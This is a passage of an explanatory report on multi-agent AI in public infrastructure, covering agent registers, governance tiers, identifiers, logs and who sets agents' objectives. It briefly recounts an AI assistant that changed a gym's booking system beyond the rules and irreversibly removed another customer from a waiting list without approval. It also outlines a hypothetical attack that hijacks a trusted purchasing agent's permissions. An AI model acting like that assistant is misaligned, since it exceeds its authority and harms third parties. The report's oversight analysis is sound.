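# Multi-agent AI in public infrastructure: who sets the objectives, how conflicts are resolved and who can halt the agents

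## What multi-agent AI in public infrastructure is and where it runs

Multi-agent AI in public infrastructure is the use of two or more AI agents that affect one another to run or advise on services the public depends on, such as traffic signals, vehicle fleets, electricity networks, supply chains and emergency warnings. An agent here is software that observes a situation, chooses actions towards an objective and carries them out with little human involvement. The objective is the goal its builders or owners have set for it, usually to raise or lower a quantity such as average speed or the cost of power.

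A multi-agent system can form without anyone planning it. A city's signal software and a taxi company's routing software become one when the signals affect which roads the taxis take and the taxis affect the queues at the signals. Different organizations are usually responsible for the different parts. The operator is the body responsible for running a piece of infrastructure, such as a city traffic department or a grid company, and the vendor is the company that builds or supplies an agent. An operator may have a contract with its own vendor but no relationship with the other firms whose agents act on the same streets.

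### How an agent chooses

An agent works in a repeating cycle. A traffic signal agent, for example, uses cameras and detectors to count the vehicles queueing on each approach to a junction. It estimates how each possible setting, such as ten more seconds of green for the northern approach or none, would affect total waiting time. It sends the best setting to the lights and counts again a little later. The new count reflects both the agent's last choice and whatever every other nearby agent did in the meantime, and the agent often cannot separate the two effects.

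The middle step, choosing, can work in very different ways. In a fixed-rule controller, an engineer has written a rule such as "if more than eight cars are waiting, extend the green by five seconds, up to a maximum of sixty." Anyone can read the rule and predict what the controller will do, but it may handle badly any situation the engineer did not think of.

Reinforcement learning replaces written rules with trial and error. The software tries actions, usually in a simulator first, and receives a score called the reward after each step. Training adjusts the software until it picks the actions with the highest expected total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The result is a set of numerical settings that nobody can read as a rule, and the agent is not penalized for anything the designers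 left out of the reward. A signal agent whose reward counts only moving vehicles gains nothing by stopping them for a pedestrian. The driverless-taxi company Pony AI uses this method in simulated traffic to train its driving software further. Its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), present the method as the way to overcome the limits of human driving data.

The newest agents are built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. With access to other programs, such a model can read a request in plain language, write a plan, run the programs, read the results and revise the plan. It can also give a physically impossible number in the same confident tone as a correct one. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that in power grids the language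 model should plan and explain, a trusted engineering program should do the arithmetic, and a separate check should decide whether the result goes to the operator. In a test on scheduling electric-car charging, the language model alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet as the version with the trusted program. On a harder task, repairing simulated grid faults, the combined system fixed only 17 of 39 cases, though a system with a check can at least report a failure instead of inventing a repair.

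### Why sound agents can fail together

Suppose two driverless-taxi fleets each have 300 vehicles an hour to send across town. Mill Road takes 14 minutes. River Road takes 10 and has room for 400 more vehicles an hour before it jams. Each fleet's routing agent checks River Road, finds room for its 300 vehicles and sends them that way. Together the fleets send 600 an hour, and the road jams. A few minutes later, both agents detect the jam and switch all their vehicles to Mill Road.

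Neither agent is faulty. An engineer who tested either one against recorded traffic would have passed it, because recorded traffic does not react to what the agent does. The jam is an emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole system that nobody designed any single agent to produce.

Rare events make this worse. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI attached to physical equipment in critical infrastructure copes with the kinds of uncertainty that statistics can represent, but struggles when one failure sets off another and conditions leave the range assumed in training. They propose bounded autonomy, which lets the agent act freely only within limits set by people.

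It is not obvious who should set those limits in the invented district. Three questions need answers before the next jam. Who sets the objectives? Should a fleet's routing agent count the delay it causes everyone else, for example? Who or what decides between two agents that propose incompatible actions? And who can order the agents to halt, given that two private companies own them and the city owns the road? The answers depend heavily on whether one set of rules covers all the agents, some of them or none.

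The questions are more urgent when there are fewer checks between an agent's choice and its effect. Some agents only advise, leaving a person to decide and act. Others prepare an action and wait for approval, and others act alone while people watch and step in afterwards if they notice something wrong. All three kinds are in use in late 2026, and the mix varies considerably between domains.

### Traffic signals

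Shanghai's traffic police began piloting an AI congestion model in March 2025 and were using it at 360 junctions by the end of that year. 杨 (2026), reporting on a police press conference for the Xinmin Evening News, says the average speed at those junctions rose from 21.87 to 24.53 km/h, according to data from an outside navigation service. Congestion alerts took 5 to 10 seconds instead of 5 to 10 minutes, and new signal plans took effect in real time instead of after one or two weeks. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) also reports that the police planned to reach 1,800 junctions by the end of October.

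By July the model had become what the police call an agent and was running at more than 1,200 junctions, on 15 selected roads and in 5 core areas. The reported speed gains were 4.1% at junctions, 14.3% on the roads and 12% in the core areas. These figures come from *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (新华社, 2026), an article by the state news agency Xinhua that quotes the police. It prints the percentages straight after a police official's remarks and gives no baseline. A police officer gives newer figures in *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源* (周, 2026), a December article in the newspaper Jiefang Daily.

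| 2026 | Junctions covered | Gain at junctions | Gain on selected roads | Gain in core areas | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 360 | 12.9% | – | – | 杨 |
| July | over 1,200 | 4.1% | 14.3% | 12% | 新华社 |
| December | over 1,800 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 周 |

The junction column is hard to interpret. Part of the drop from January to July can be explained by the choice of sites, since the pilot went to important and congested junctions, which had the most to gain, and later additions were presumably quieter. That does not explain the climb back to 11.9% after another 600 junctions, though better software, a different season or a different baseline might. The January speeds also do not quite match the January percentage, since a rise from 21.87 to 24.53 km/h is 12.2%.

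Comparing the change in traffic speed at junctions with the agent to the change over the same weeks at similar junctions without it would show how much of the gain is due to the agent. In an invented example, speeds rise from 20 to 22.4 km/h with the agent and from 20 to 21.6 km/h without it. The headline gain is 12%, but the agent accounts for only 0.8 km/h, or 4%. Because Shanghai added junctions in stages, the police could have chosen at random which came first and obtained a fair comparison with little extra work. They could still switch the agent off at randomly chosen junctions in alternate weeks. The comparison junctions would have to be far enough away that the agent was not moving queues onto them.

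A good test would also separate the effect of the signals from that of the road works, because the agent sets lights and also recommends changes to the road. Around the Wujiaochang shopping district it traced much of the congestion to a single junction, where a narrow cycle lane overflowed and the next set of lights downstream was badly timed. It recommended widening the lane and holding right-turning cars whenever the queue of bicycles grew long. The police then drew up a plan that clears the downstream queue 12 seconds before releasing the traffic behind it. 周 reports that system alerts for conflicts between cars and bicycles in the evening peak fell from over 300 a day to just over 20, but a wider cycle lane would have helped regardless of who suggested it.

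In Shanghai, the agent advises on lanes and layouts, and people decide. It is much closer to acting alone on signal timing, since plans go out in real time, though neither 杨 nor 新华社 reports whether an officer approves each plan.

Beijing has a clearer example of a multi-agent system. Since June 2026 the district of Chaoyang has put signal agents at 62 junctions, and the vendor describes five agents working together: one coordinates, one diagnoses the cause of a queue, one works out new timings, one carries them out and one evaluates the result. In 人民網日本語版's *「AI交通警察」が管理する北京の道路で信号待ちが大幅減少* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, the vendor calls the whole process a closed loop. Outside peak hours, a driver going up and down Chaoyang Road passes 58 signals and now stops at 7 or 8, down from 18 or 19. The count leaves out drivers on the side streets, who are the most likely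 to be delayed by changes that speed up the main road. 新京报's *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a commentary in the Beijing News, welcomes the change from fixed timetables but points out that the agents depend on sensors and network links, and calls for a plan that lets people take over quickly when those fail.

### Driverless taxis

A robotaxi steers, brakes and picks its route with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the largest American operator, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Pony AI counted 2,768 on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide had over 1,800 at the end of July, according to *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (虎嗅, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

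虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) notes that Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October, but that Baidu did not disclose the size of the fleet in its third-quarter results. A city would need that figure to know how many driverless cars could stop on its roads at once. The same article reports that Apollo Go stopped taking paying passengers across Wuhan after a number of its cars stalled there in late March.

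These fleets are small compared with the number of private cars in any large city, but they are concentrated in a few places. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds in the state regulator's data that nearly half the miles Waymo's cars now drive are empty. The company's software chooses where an empty car waits and which road it takes to get there, and the city's signal agents have to handle the resulting traffic.

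### Electricity

An electricity grid allows much less time to react than traffic does. Its wires store almost no energy, so power stations and batteries must supply at every moment what customers are using. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators make up the shortfall from the energy of their own motion. This slows them down and lowers the frequency of the alternating current below its normal 50 cycles a second in Europe or 60 in North America. The initial rate of fall is roughly f₀ΔP/2H, where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall as a share of the generating capacity then running, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply full output. If a European grid with an H of 4 seconds suddenly loses 5% of its supply, frequency starts falling by about 0.3 cycles a second every second. If nothing reacted, it would take a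 little over three seconds to reach 49 cycles a second, the level at which continental European grids start disconnecting some customers automatically to keep the rest supplied. Too much supply raises the frequency, which is also dangerous.

No person can work at that speed, so grids have relied on automatic controllers for decades. Most automation close to the customer follows fixed rules and acts alone. Thermostats, car chargers and home batteries respond to a timetable or a price within limits the household has chosen. Automatic switches on a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood, can find a fault, disconnect the damaged section and reconnect the healthy ones from another line. One car charger hardly matters to the grid, but if a hundred thousand start at the same cheap hour, each drawing 7 kilowatts, they add 700 megawatts of demand, about the output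 of a large power station.

Language-model agents now help the engineers who run the high-voltage network, but only with studies. A typical study simulates the failure of each line or generator in turn to see what would happen. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how RTE, the French transmission operator, is connecting agents to its simulator. A planning agent breaks the engineer's question into steps, the engineer approves the plan, other agents run the simulations, and the engineer checks the results before the next round. In early tests, the software completed a multi-step failure study on standard test networks and on full-size models of the French grid. RTE has not yet measured how often the software gets such studies right, and Picault and Goubet list reliability and error recovery among the problems to solve before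 operational use.

These agents do not operate live switches. A mistake can still matter because operators plan real actions from study results, but an engineer has a chance to catch it first, which is not the case with a car charger.

### Supply chains and public warnings

Software agents have been negotiating supply-chain deals for some years. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek et al., 2022) describes a pilot in which Walmart used a program from Pactum AI to negotiate with 89 suppliers that were too small for its buyers to bargain with individually. The program reached agreement with 64% of them, acting alone within terms Walmart had set beforehand. In that pilot, people negotiated for the suppliers. Once a supplier also uses software to negotiate, the negotiation becomes a multi-agent system, and the two companies have different ideas of a good result.

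Public warning is among the more cautious uses of AI in public infrastructure. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) describes a neural network trained to forecast river floods in places where no gauges measure the water. Its five-day forecasts were about as reliable as an established global system's same-day estimates. Google built the model into a service that publishes forecasts for more than 80 countries. The service only advises local authorities, who decide whether to evacuate a town and are accountable for both missed floods and unnecessary evacuations.

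### Adoption ahead of safeguards

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) worry about how long people will keep making such decisions. Their paper *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, finds that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can guard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. AI and infrastructure now also depend on each other, because AI helps to manage power and communications, and the data centres behind it cannot run without power, water and communications.

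This is a prediction, and the deployments of late 2026 fit it to varying degrees. RTE's engineers still approve each stage of a study, while Beijing's signal agents diagnose, decide and act in one loop. Pendleton and colleagues expect more systems like Beijing's. They warn that as AI gradually takes over human work, people will have fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They want remedies in place before deployments become too difficult and expensive to undo.

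## Listing the agents, their owners and their powers

People have to know that an agent exists before they can give it an objective or order it to stop. Governing a multi-agent system therefore starts with a register that lists every agent able to affect the service, whoever owns it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports near-universal agreement on this among practitioners who work with company agents. They wanted a register to show which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One worry was that companies were creating thousands of agents with nobody clearly accountable for them.

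The operator of a road or power line needs more than those four facts, because agents there move equipment and many of those agents belong to someone else.

### The invented district

The worked examples from here on come from one invented city district, the one with Mill Road and River Road. Only one of its two taxi fleets appears from now on, to keep the register short. Eight agents matter:

- The city's signal agent sets the lights at 30 junctions.
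- A robotaxi company's routing agent directs 150 cars.
- A bus company's depot agent decides when 40 electric buses charge.
- A charging company's agent shares out power among 40 public car chargers.
- A food distributor's supply-chain agent runs a cold store. It orders stock, books lorries and chooses when the refrigeration works hardest.
- A battery manufacturer's agent charges and discharges batteries in 400 homes.
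- The electricity utility's feeder agent operates the switches on the line that supplies the district.
- The city's flood-warning agent forecasts the river level and drafts warnings for an officer to approve.

The city keeps the register and asks the other owners for their entries. Four of the eight look like this:

| | Signal agent | Feeder agent | Taxi routing agent | Cold-store agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
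| Owner | City | Electricity utility | Taxi company | Food distributor |
| Vendor | Signal software firm | Grid equipment firm | Taxi company itself | Logistics software firm |
| Underlying model | Reinforcement learning, version 3.2 | Fixed rules, version 7 | Unknown | Commercial language model; its maker updates it without notice |
| Objective | Cut average waiting time | Keep as many customers supplied as possible | Unknown; probably short pick-up times | Keep food below −18 °C at the lowest cost |
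| Data read | Cameras, road detectors, river alerts | Voltage, current, switch positions | Bookings, car positions, live traffic | Stock levels, power prices, suppliers' emails |
| Equipment it can move | Lights at 30 junctions, 7 to 60 seconds of green | 6 switches | 150 cars | Refrigeration up to 0.5 MW; orders up to €20,000 |
| Credentials | Its own account on the signal network | Its own digital certificate | None on city systems | The buyer's email account and password |
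| Agents it affects | Taxi routing, bus depot | Depot, chargers, cold store, batteries | Signal agent | Feeder agent, suppliers' agents |
| Person answerable | City traffic manager | Utility's control-room manager | Unknown | Warehouse manager |

The "unknown" cells are worth having. They give the city three questions to put to the taxi company.

### Filling in the columns

The equipment column needs exact limits. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) illustrates why with a rule that lets an agent reach the payment system but does not specify which payments it may make. Similarly, the entry "controls the signals" would not specify whether the agent can hold a light red for ten minutes.

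Exact limits also let the city add up the rows and find problems that no single owner's records would reveal. Suppose the district's power line can carry 8 MW, and homes and shops use 3 MW on a winter evening, leaving 5 MW. The bus depot can draw 3 MW, the public chargers 2 MW, the home batteries 2 MW and the cold store 0.5 MW. Any one of them fits within the 5 MW, but together they can draw 7.5 MW, which is 2.5 MW too much.

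The credentials column records which account, password or digital key an agent uses. The cold store's agent logs in as the buyer, so if it orders ten tonnes of fish at midnight, the order will appear in every log as the buyer's. *Five Primitives* describes borrowed accounts as a common workaround. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that only 21.9% of organizations give agents separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that let one program use another. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organizations could not clearly distinguish what people had done from what agents had done. These figures cover organizations in general. Infrastructure operators may be stricter about accounts, though some may have old equipment with one password for everybody.

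For the last column, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for a named human owner who is accountable in practice as well as on paper. A fair test in the district would be whether the traffic manager hears about a signal fault the same day and can get the software changed. *The Integrator Advantage* splits the role between a business owner and a technical owner. This split would suit the signal agent because the traffic manager can answer for a decision to favour main roads but probably not for a bug.

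*Who Governs the Machine?* also proposes tying each agent's identifier to its model version and settings. Test results for version 3.2 may not hold for version 3.3, and the maker of the cold store's language model decides when to change it. The distributor should at least record the date of each change it learns about.

Entries also go out of date when other agents start to rely on the one listed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives a hypothetical example. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only on the first day. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all the agent's permissions, alters contracts and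 approves payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, the agencies also want operators to log every change in an agent's identity or privileges, which would show when a register entry needs revising.

The agencies advise organizations to use such agents only for low-risk tasks, although they acknowledge that agents already operate across critical infrastructure. The cold store seems to conflict with that advice, because an agent that reads emails from strangers also controls the refrigeration.

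### Finding agents that nobody declared

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report that a customer's AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal. A register of the gym's own software would not have included the assistant.

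*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, warns that an organization may think it governs every agent in its system because it expects to deal only with people outside the organization. Once a customer or supplier uses an agent, the system contains one that the organization does not control.

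A search for such agents works better if it starts from the equipment rather than the organization chart. For every signal, switch, charger and booking system, the operator lists each account that can change it and finds out who or what uses that account. An account that is active at four in the morning, or that works faster than anyone can type, is worth checking because an agent may be using it. Purchase records can miss agents. Reid and colleagues note that suppliers are building agents into everyday office tools, so one can arrive in an update without anyone ordering it.

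Some agents, such as the home batteries, never log in to anything the operator owns. They act directly on the power line, so the operator can detect them only by their physical effects. If demand jumps by 2 MW within a minute of a fall in the price of power, hundreds of machines are probably following the same instruction. The utility can enter "unknown agent, about 2 MW, follows the price" in the register and assign an engineer to identify it.

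Operators can also use contracts to require suppliers and large customers to declare their agents and report changes. This will miss anyone who has no contract or who lies, and Reid and colleagues do not think that disclosure is enforceable. An undeclared agent can use the web page meant for people, and agents are getting better at solving the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving agents a reason to declare themselves. A service would open a separate channel for agents and make it faster or more generous than the one for people. The district's charging company might let declared agents reserve ten chargers at a time and limit everyone on the ordinary app to one. During an incident, the company could close the agents' channel without locking out drivers. But monitoring that channel would miss every agent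 that stayed on the ordinary app.

### Three governance tiers

After listing the agents, the operator has to work out how much control it has over each one. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers, based on the minimum set of rules that binds two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who can change an agent | Who can see its records | Where the operator's reach ends | Example from the invented district |
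|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The one organization that governs every agent | The same organization | At the edge of the whole system | Signal agent and flood-warning agent |
| Federated governance | Each owner changes its own, within rules that all have accepted | Each owner sees its own, plus whatever the rules oblige others to share | At its own agents; beyond them it depends on the shared rules | Feeder agent and bus depot agent |
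| Open environment | Each owner, if anyone can identify the owner | Each owner sees only its own | At its own agents and equipment | Signal agent and taxi routing agent |

One district therefore spans all three tiers, and the signal agent and the cold-store agent each appear in two of them. The cold-store agent has a federated relationship with the feeder agent, because the distributor has signed the utility's connection agreement, and an open one with the agents of suppliers it has never dealt with. Because one agent can appear in two tiers, the register should record a tier for each pair of agents that affect each other.

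Even under singular governance, the city may not fully control its agents. It owns both the signal agent and the flood-warning agent, but a vendor may run the software and hold the logs. Reid and colleagues count an owner and its vendor as joint deployers of one agent, so this arrangement remains singular governance. But the city will have no real control over the agent without a contract that entitles it to the logs and to a say over updates. Reid and colleagues also allow "organization" to mean a division or even a team. If the traffic department and the flood office cannot give each other orders, the city should treat their agents as federated until somebody in charge of both settles the rules.

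*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a plain summary by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources of the report it commissioned, compares federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. Two national regulators and two air traffic control systems handle the flight without difficulty because both countries follow a shared framework. In the district, the connection agreement provides that framework. It caps the depot's power draw and requires the bus company to hand over charging records after a fault. But the utility cannot rewrite the depot's software, and if the depot's agent breaks the cap, the utility has to rely on whatever remedy the agreement provides.

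Classifying the signal agent and the taxi agent as an open pair takes some judgement. Traffic law governs how every car drives, but the invented city has no agreement with the taxi company about routing. The city can change its own lights and close its own roads, but it cannot see why 80 taxis turned into Mill Road. Reid and colleagues point out that the tier depends on deployment decisions, not the agents' capabilities, so the city may be able to change it. If the city controls the company's permit or pick-up bays, it can ask for routing records in return and make the relationship federated.

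An operator can rely on this scheme only to a limited extent, because Reid and colleagues cover only agents built on large language models. They mention self-driving cars as another kind of agent but exclude them, and they say only that their framework may extend to reinforcement learning. Of the four agents in the register, only the cold store's clearly qualifies.

The tiers probably carry over, since they describe ownership and agreements. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources similarly ties the available controls to shared governance, not to the agents' design. The report's lists of failures carry over less well, because many of them involve agents misreading each other's messages or giving in to a majority, and a feeder agent that follows fixed rules does neither.

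### Identifiers and activity logs

To match an action to an entry in the register, investigators need an identifier that accompanies the action. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work. The identifier might be a line of text that software adds to an agent's requests. Its designers have to choose which actions carry it, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or shows only that some agent was involved. When a robotaxi reserves a public charger, for example, the charging company might see which agent made the booking, while the next driver in the queue sees only that an agent did.

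An identifier can also lead to an agent card, which describes the underlying model and its test results, the running copy's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. The city could copy much of its register from such cards.

In a 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues compare agent identifiers to the tail numbers on aircraft, and the link between an agent and its owner to a car's licence plate. The link need not be public, as long as an authorized body can look it up. Linking agents to owners matters because one person can run many agents. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

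Somebody also has to check the claims on the cards. Chan and colleagues cite the discouraging example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The sites that most need to look respectable are the most likely to apply for a seal that nobody checks, and one analysis found that TRUSTe-certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

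Activity logs record what an agent received and what it did. If the district's power line fails at 18:04, the utility will have to check three companies' logs to find out whether the cold store, the depot or the batteries increased their demand at 18:03. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers that distinguish individual running copies of an agent, since a log that shows only the product's name does not show which copy acted.

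*Five Primitives* points out that the party that writes and stores the log is usually the one whose conduct is in question. Under federated governance, each participant can sign its part of a shared log with a cryptographic key. A signature does not prove that an entry was true, but it makes later tampering detectable, including any changes the bus company makes to its own entries.

### What they cost

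Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that if agents act for people in most areas of life, information about the agents amounts to information about the people. The district's home-battery log would show when each family gets up, goes out and leaves for a holiday, and the taxi log would show where people travel.

Their remedy is to limit how many records each party can see and in how much detail. Records can be totals, individual entries without names, or entries with names. A party can have access to everything, only the results of approved searches, or only specific records it has given a good reason to see. The utility could receive the total battery power for each street every five minutes, but would have to apply for a single household's record after a fault. The street totals would have been enough to spot the 2 MW jump.

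Detailed logs also take money to store and skill to read. Some harms appear long after an agent has gone, so owners may have to keep its logs for years. But Chan and colleagues found AI companies promising business customers not to log their data, and under Google's version of this promise the logs lasted 72 hours. If the cold store's vendor bought a service like that, an investigator who arrived on the fourth day would find the logs deleted.

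Identifiers also create security risks. The 2025 paper notes that attackers could steal them or use leaked activity records to pick out valuable targets. An identifier that shows investigators which agent operates the feeder switches would also be useful to a saboteur.

### Governments or firms

People disagree about who should build this infrastructure. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private firms to build most of it, because customers prefer agents that they can control and that websites will accept. Governments would play a small part, letting agents' software verify official IDs and watching for problems, including by collecting information on the use of agents in critical infrastructure. Chan concedes that firms have less commercial incentive to address risks to a whole system, since few customers choose an agent on that basis.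 In finance, the United States created its council for monitoring such risks only after the 2008 crisis.

Reid and colleagues are less hopeful about open environments. A company has no reason to issue identities to agents it does not control, and agents that people run on their own computers have no comparable issuer. The researchers think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to issue these identities, but they report that none has taken on the role.

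Both sides cite the history of web encryption. Chan credits private companies with promoting it, while Reid and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt, which made the necessary certificates free and automatic. The accounts are compatible and together suggest that firms will identify the agents they profit from, while somebody else has to pay to identify the rest. In the invented district, the taxi company would probably give its agent an identifier without much prompting, but a resident's home-made assistant would not have one.

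Public bodies have started work on identifying agents, but most of it is still at the planning stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project on agent identity that the US standards agency NIST is planning. The project will begin with agents inside a single enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the hardest for a city to identify. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the plan drew over 600 formal responses. CPO Magazine reports that Estonia is considering a state digital ID for agents, with a tracking number and a log of the potentially harmful permissions each agent holds.

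The European Union already requires registration of some AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds three weaknesses in the EU register. Once a system is running, nothing ties its conduct to its entry, registration does not cover the data the system acts on, and agents used for purposes outside the law's high-risk list, probably the majority of agents, are left out. It also describes legal scholar Werbach's proposal to give registered agents legal protections, so that the firms deploying them have a reason to register.

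Operators do not have to wait for any of this where they control access. The utility can refuse to connect a depot whose agent has no identifier, and the city can write the same condition into a taxi permit if it issues one. Neither has much leverage over the 400 home batteries, which their owners have already installed. The utility may have to pay for that information, perhaps by offering the battery manufacturer a fee for easing the evening peak.

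## Deciding who sets the objectives

The register lists the signal agent's objective as "cut average waiting time", but doesn't specify whose waiting time counts. If the software averages over vehicles, a bus with forty passengers counts the same as a car with one, and a pedestrian waiting to cross may not count at all. Somebody decided whose time to count, perhaps without realizing it.

Several bodies usually help set an agent's objectives. Legislators and regulators set legal duties. The operator writes a policy to meet them, a procurement contract turns part of that policy into requirements, and the vendor supplies software with its own defaults. If the agent runs on a language model, the model's developer has added rules too. The staff who use the agent then adjust its settings. A change at any of these layers can alter what the agent does, even if every document above it stays the same.

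### Fair use of road space, from statute to settings

Fairness between road users is a good goal to follow down the layers, because almost everyone supports it and almost nobody defines it.

In England, the Traffic Management Act 2004 requires local authorities to secure the "expeditious movement of traffic" as far as is reasonably practicable. Gateshead Council points out that the Act counts pedestrians as traffic. In *Emergency Transport Plan*, the barrister Goudie (2021) cites a 2013 case in which the court upheld Devon's ban on motor vehicles on part of a road because the ban served road safety. The statute therefore allows very different policies, and an engineer who reads "traffic" as "vehicles" changes the objective even though the law stays the same.

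Operators' policies can be more exact. The *Road User Space Allocation Procedure* (2021) of Transport for NSW, the transport agency of New South Wales, Australia, sets a fixed order in which staff consider road users: people spending time in the street, then walkers, cyclists, public transport, freight and, last, private vehicles. It covers time as well as physical space, so it should apply to green lights as well as lanes. When there is too little room, staff first reduce the allocation for the group they are considering. They may take space from a group higher in the order only if that group ends up at least as well off.

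The agency later reviewed how its staff were using the policy. The campaign group Better Streets summarises the results in *How is the road user space allocation policy being implemented in NSW?* Staff often did not know about the policy or misunderstood it, and it played no part in the business cases and economic appraisals that projects need to get funding. An appraisal that counts mostly drivers' time could reverse the policy's order of priority without anyone repealing the policy.

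The contract with the vendor also affects who sets the objectives. Greater Manchester's transport authority wants people to make half of all daily journeys by public transport, by bicycle or on foot by 2040. In May 2026 it announced that it had chosen the signal software Yutraffic FUSION. Kurrant's *Greater Manchester Deploys Adaptive Traffic Control to Advance Bee Network Goals*, a trade-press article, reports that FUSION can weigh buses, cyclists, pedestrians and lorries separately and picks signal strategies to match policy priorities. Somebody still has to translate the 2040 target into a weight for each bus, and if the contract leaves this to the vendor's engineers, they are making transport policy.

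An operator also needs enough skilled staff to supervise a contract after signing it. In January 2026 Inside State Government reported that an auditor had found Transport for NSW had known since 2022 about significant gaps in its capacity to manage Sydney's private bus contracts and had not done enough to close them. Contracts for software that learns are unlikely to be easier to manage.

Vendors' default objectives can last for decades. ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology, says SCOOT, London's older signal system, works by minimising vehicle delay and stops. In *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management*, Transport for London (TfL) credits SCOOT with keeping traffic delay 13% lower than it would otherwise be, but acknowledges that the system was struggling to work well for everyone. TfL helped to develop FUSION, which is part of SCOOT's replacement.

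Hardware can also limit which objectives an agent can pursue. A signal controller in New South Wales accepts up to 48 inputs from vehicle detectors and up to 8 from pedestrian push-buttons, according to Transport for NSW's *Traffic Signal Operation* (2024). A button registers that somebody wants to cross, but not how many people are waiting. An agent that receives only these inputs cannot share signal time fairly per person, even if its written objective tells it to.

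The model developer's rules matter only for agents built on language models. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of a company building on its models, and that company's instructions above the user's. Suppose the invented city asked such a model to draft signal plans that are "fair to everyone". Fair could mean equal waits per person or per vehicle. If the city did not specify which, the answer would depend on how the developer trained the model, and it might change with the next version.

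At the lowest layer, staff can change priorities overnight. On 7 January 2018 Transport for NSW cut the longest signal cycle (the time the lights take to go through all their phases) in central Sydney from 110 seconds to 90. Pedestrians' waits fell by at least 18% at every measured site, and buses ran no slower on most streets. Better Streets' *Green Lights More Often* recounts that the public learned of these results only after a campaigner made an information request. The agency could have lengthened the cycle with as little publicity.

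Each controller also stores a timetable to use when it loses contact with the regional computer. If nobody updates that timetable after a policy change, the controller will go back to the old policy whenever the connection fails.

### Changes that nobody decides on

An objective can also shift when an agent gets new data. At Manly, a busy ferry stop in Sydney, thermal cameras now count the people waiting to cross, and the signals give them longer or more frequent green lights when a crowd arrives. NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports a 34% drop in people stepping out on the flashing red signal, though it gives no figures for a similar crossing without cameras. A pedestrian in a crowd of a thousand now has more influence on the lights, although "serve demand" could describe the system's objective both before and after the change.

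The government announced the Manly trial, but an ordinary software update can make the same kind of change. In early 2026, TfL committed to updating FUSION to analyse a broader range of data when making decisions. This will probably improve the signals, but any new data source counts some people better than others. Phone location data, for example, would miss children who do not carry phones.

Automatic tuning needs even less human involvement. Suppose the invented district's signal agent re-estimates demand every month from its detectors. Waits at the Mill Road crossing are long, so some people stop walking that way. Fewer people press the button, the next estimate is lower, and the agent gives the crossing even less time. After a year, pedestrians wait much longer than the council intended, though nobody decided that they should.

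An update to the cold store's language model can have a similar effect. Even if the wording of the agent's instruction stays the same, the new version may let the food get closer to the temperature limit. The warehouse manager would have approved the instruction but not the way the agent now applies it.

### How other services divide the decision

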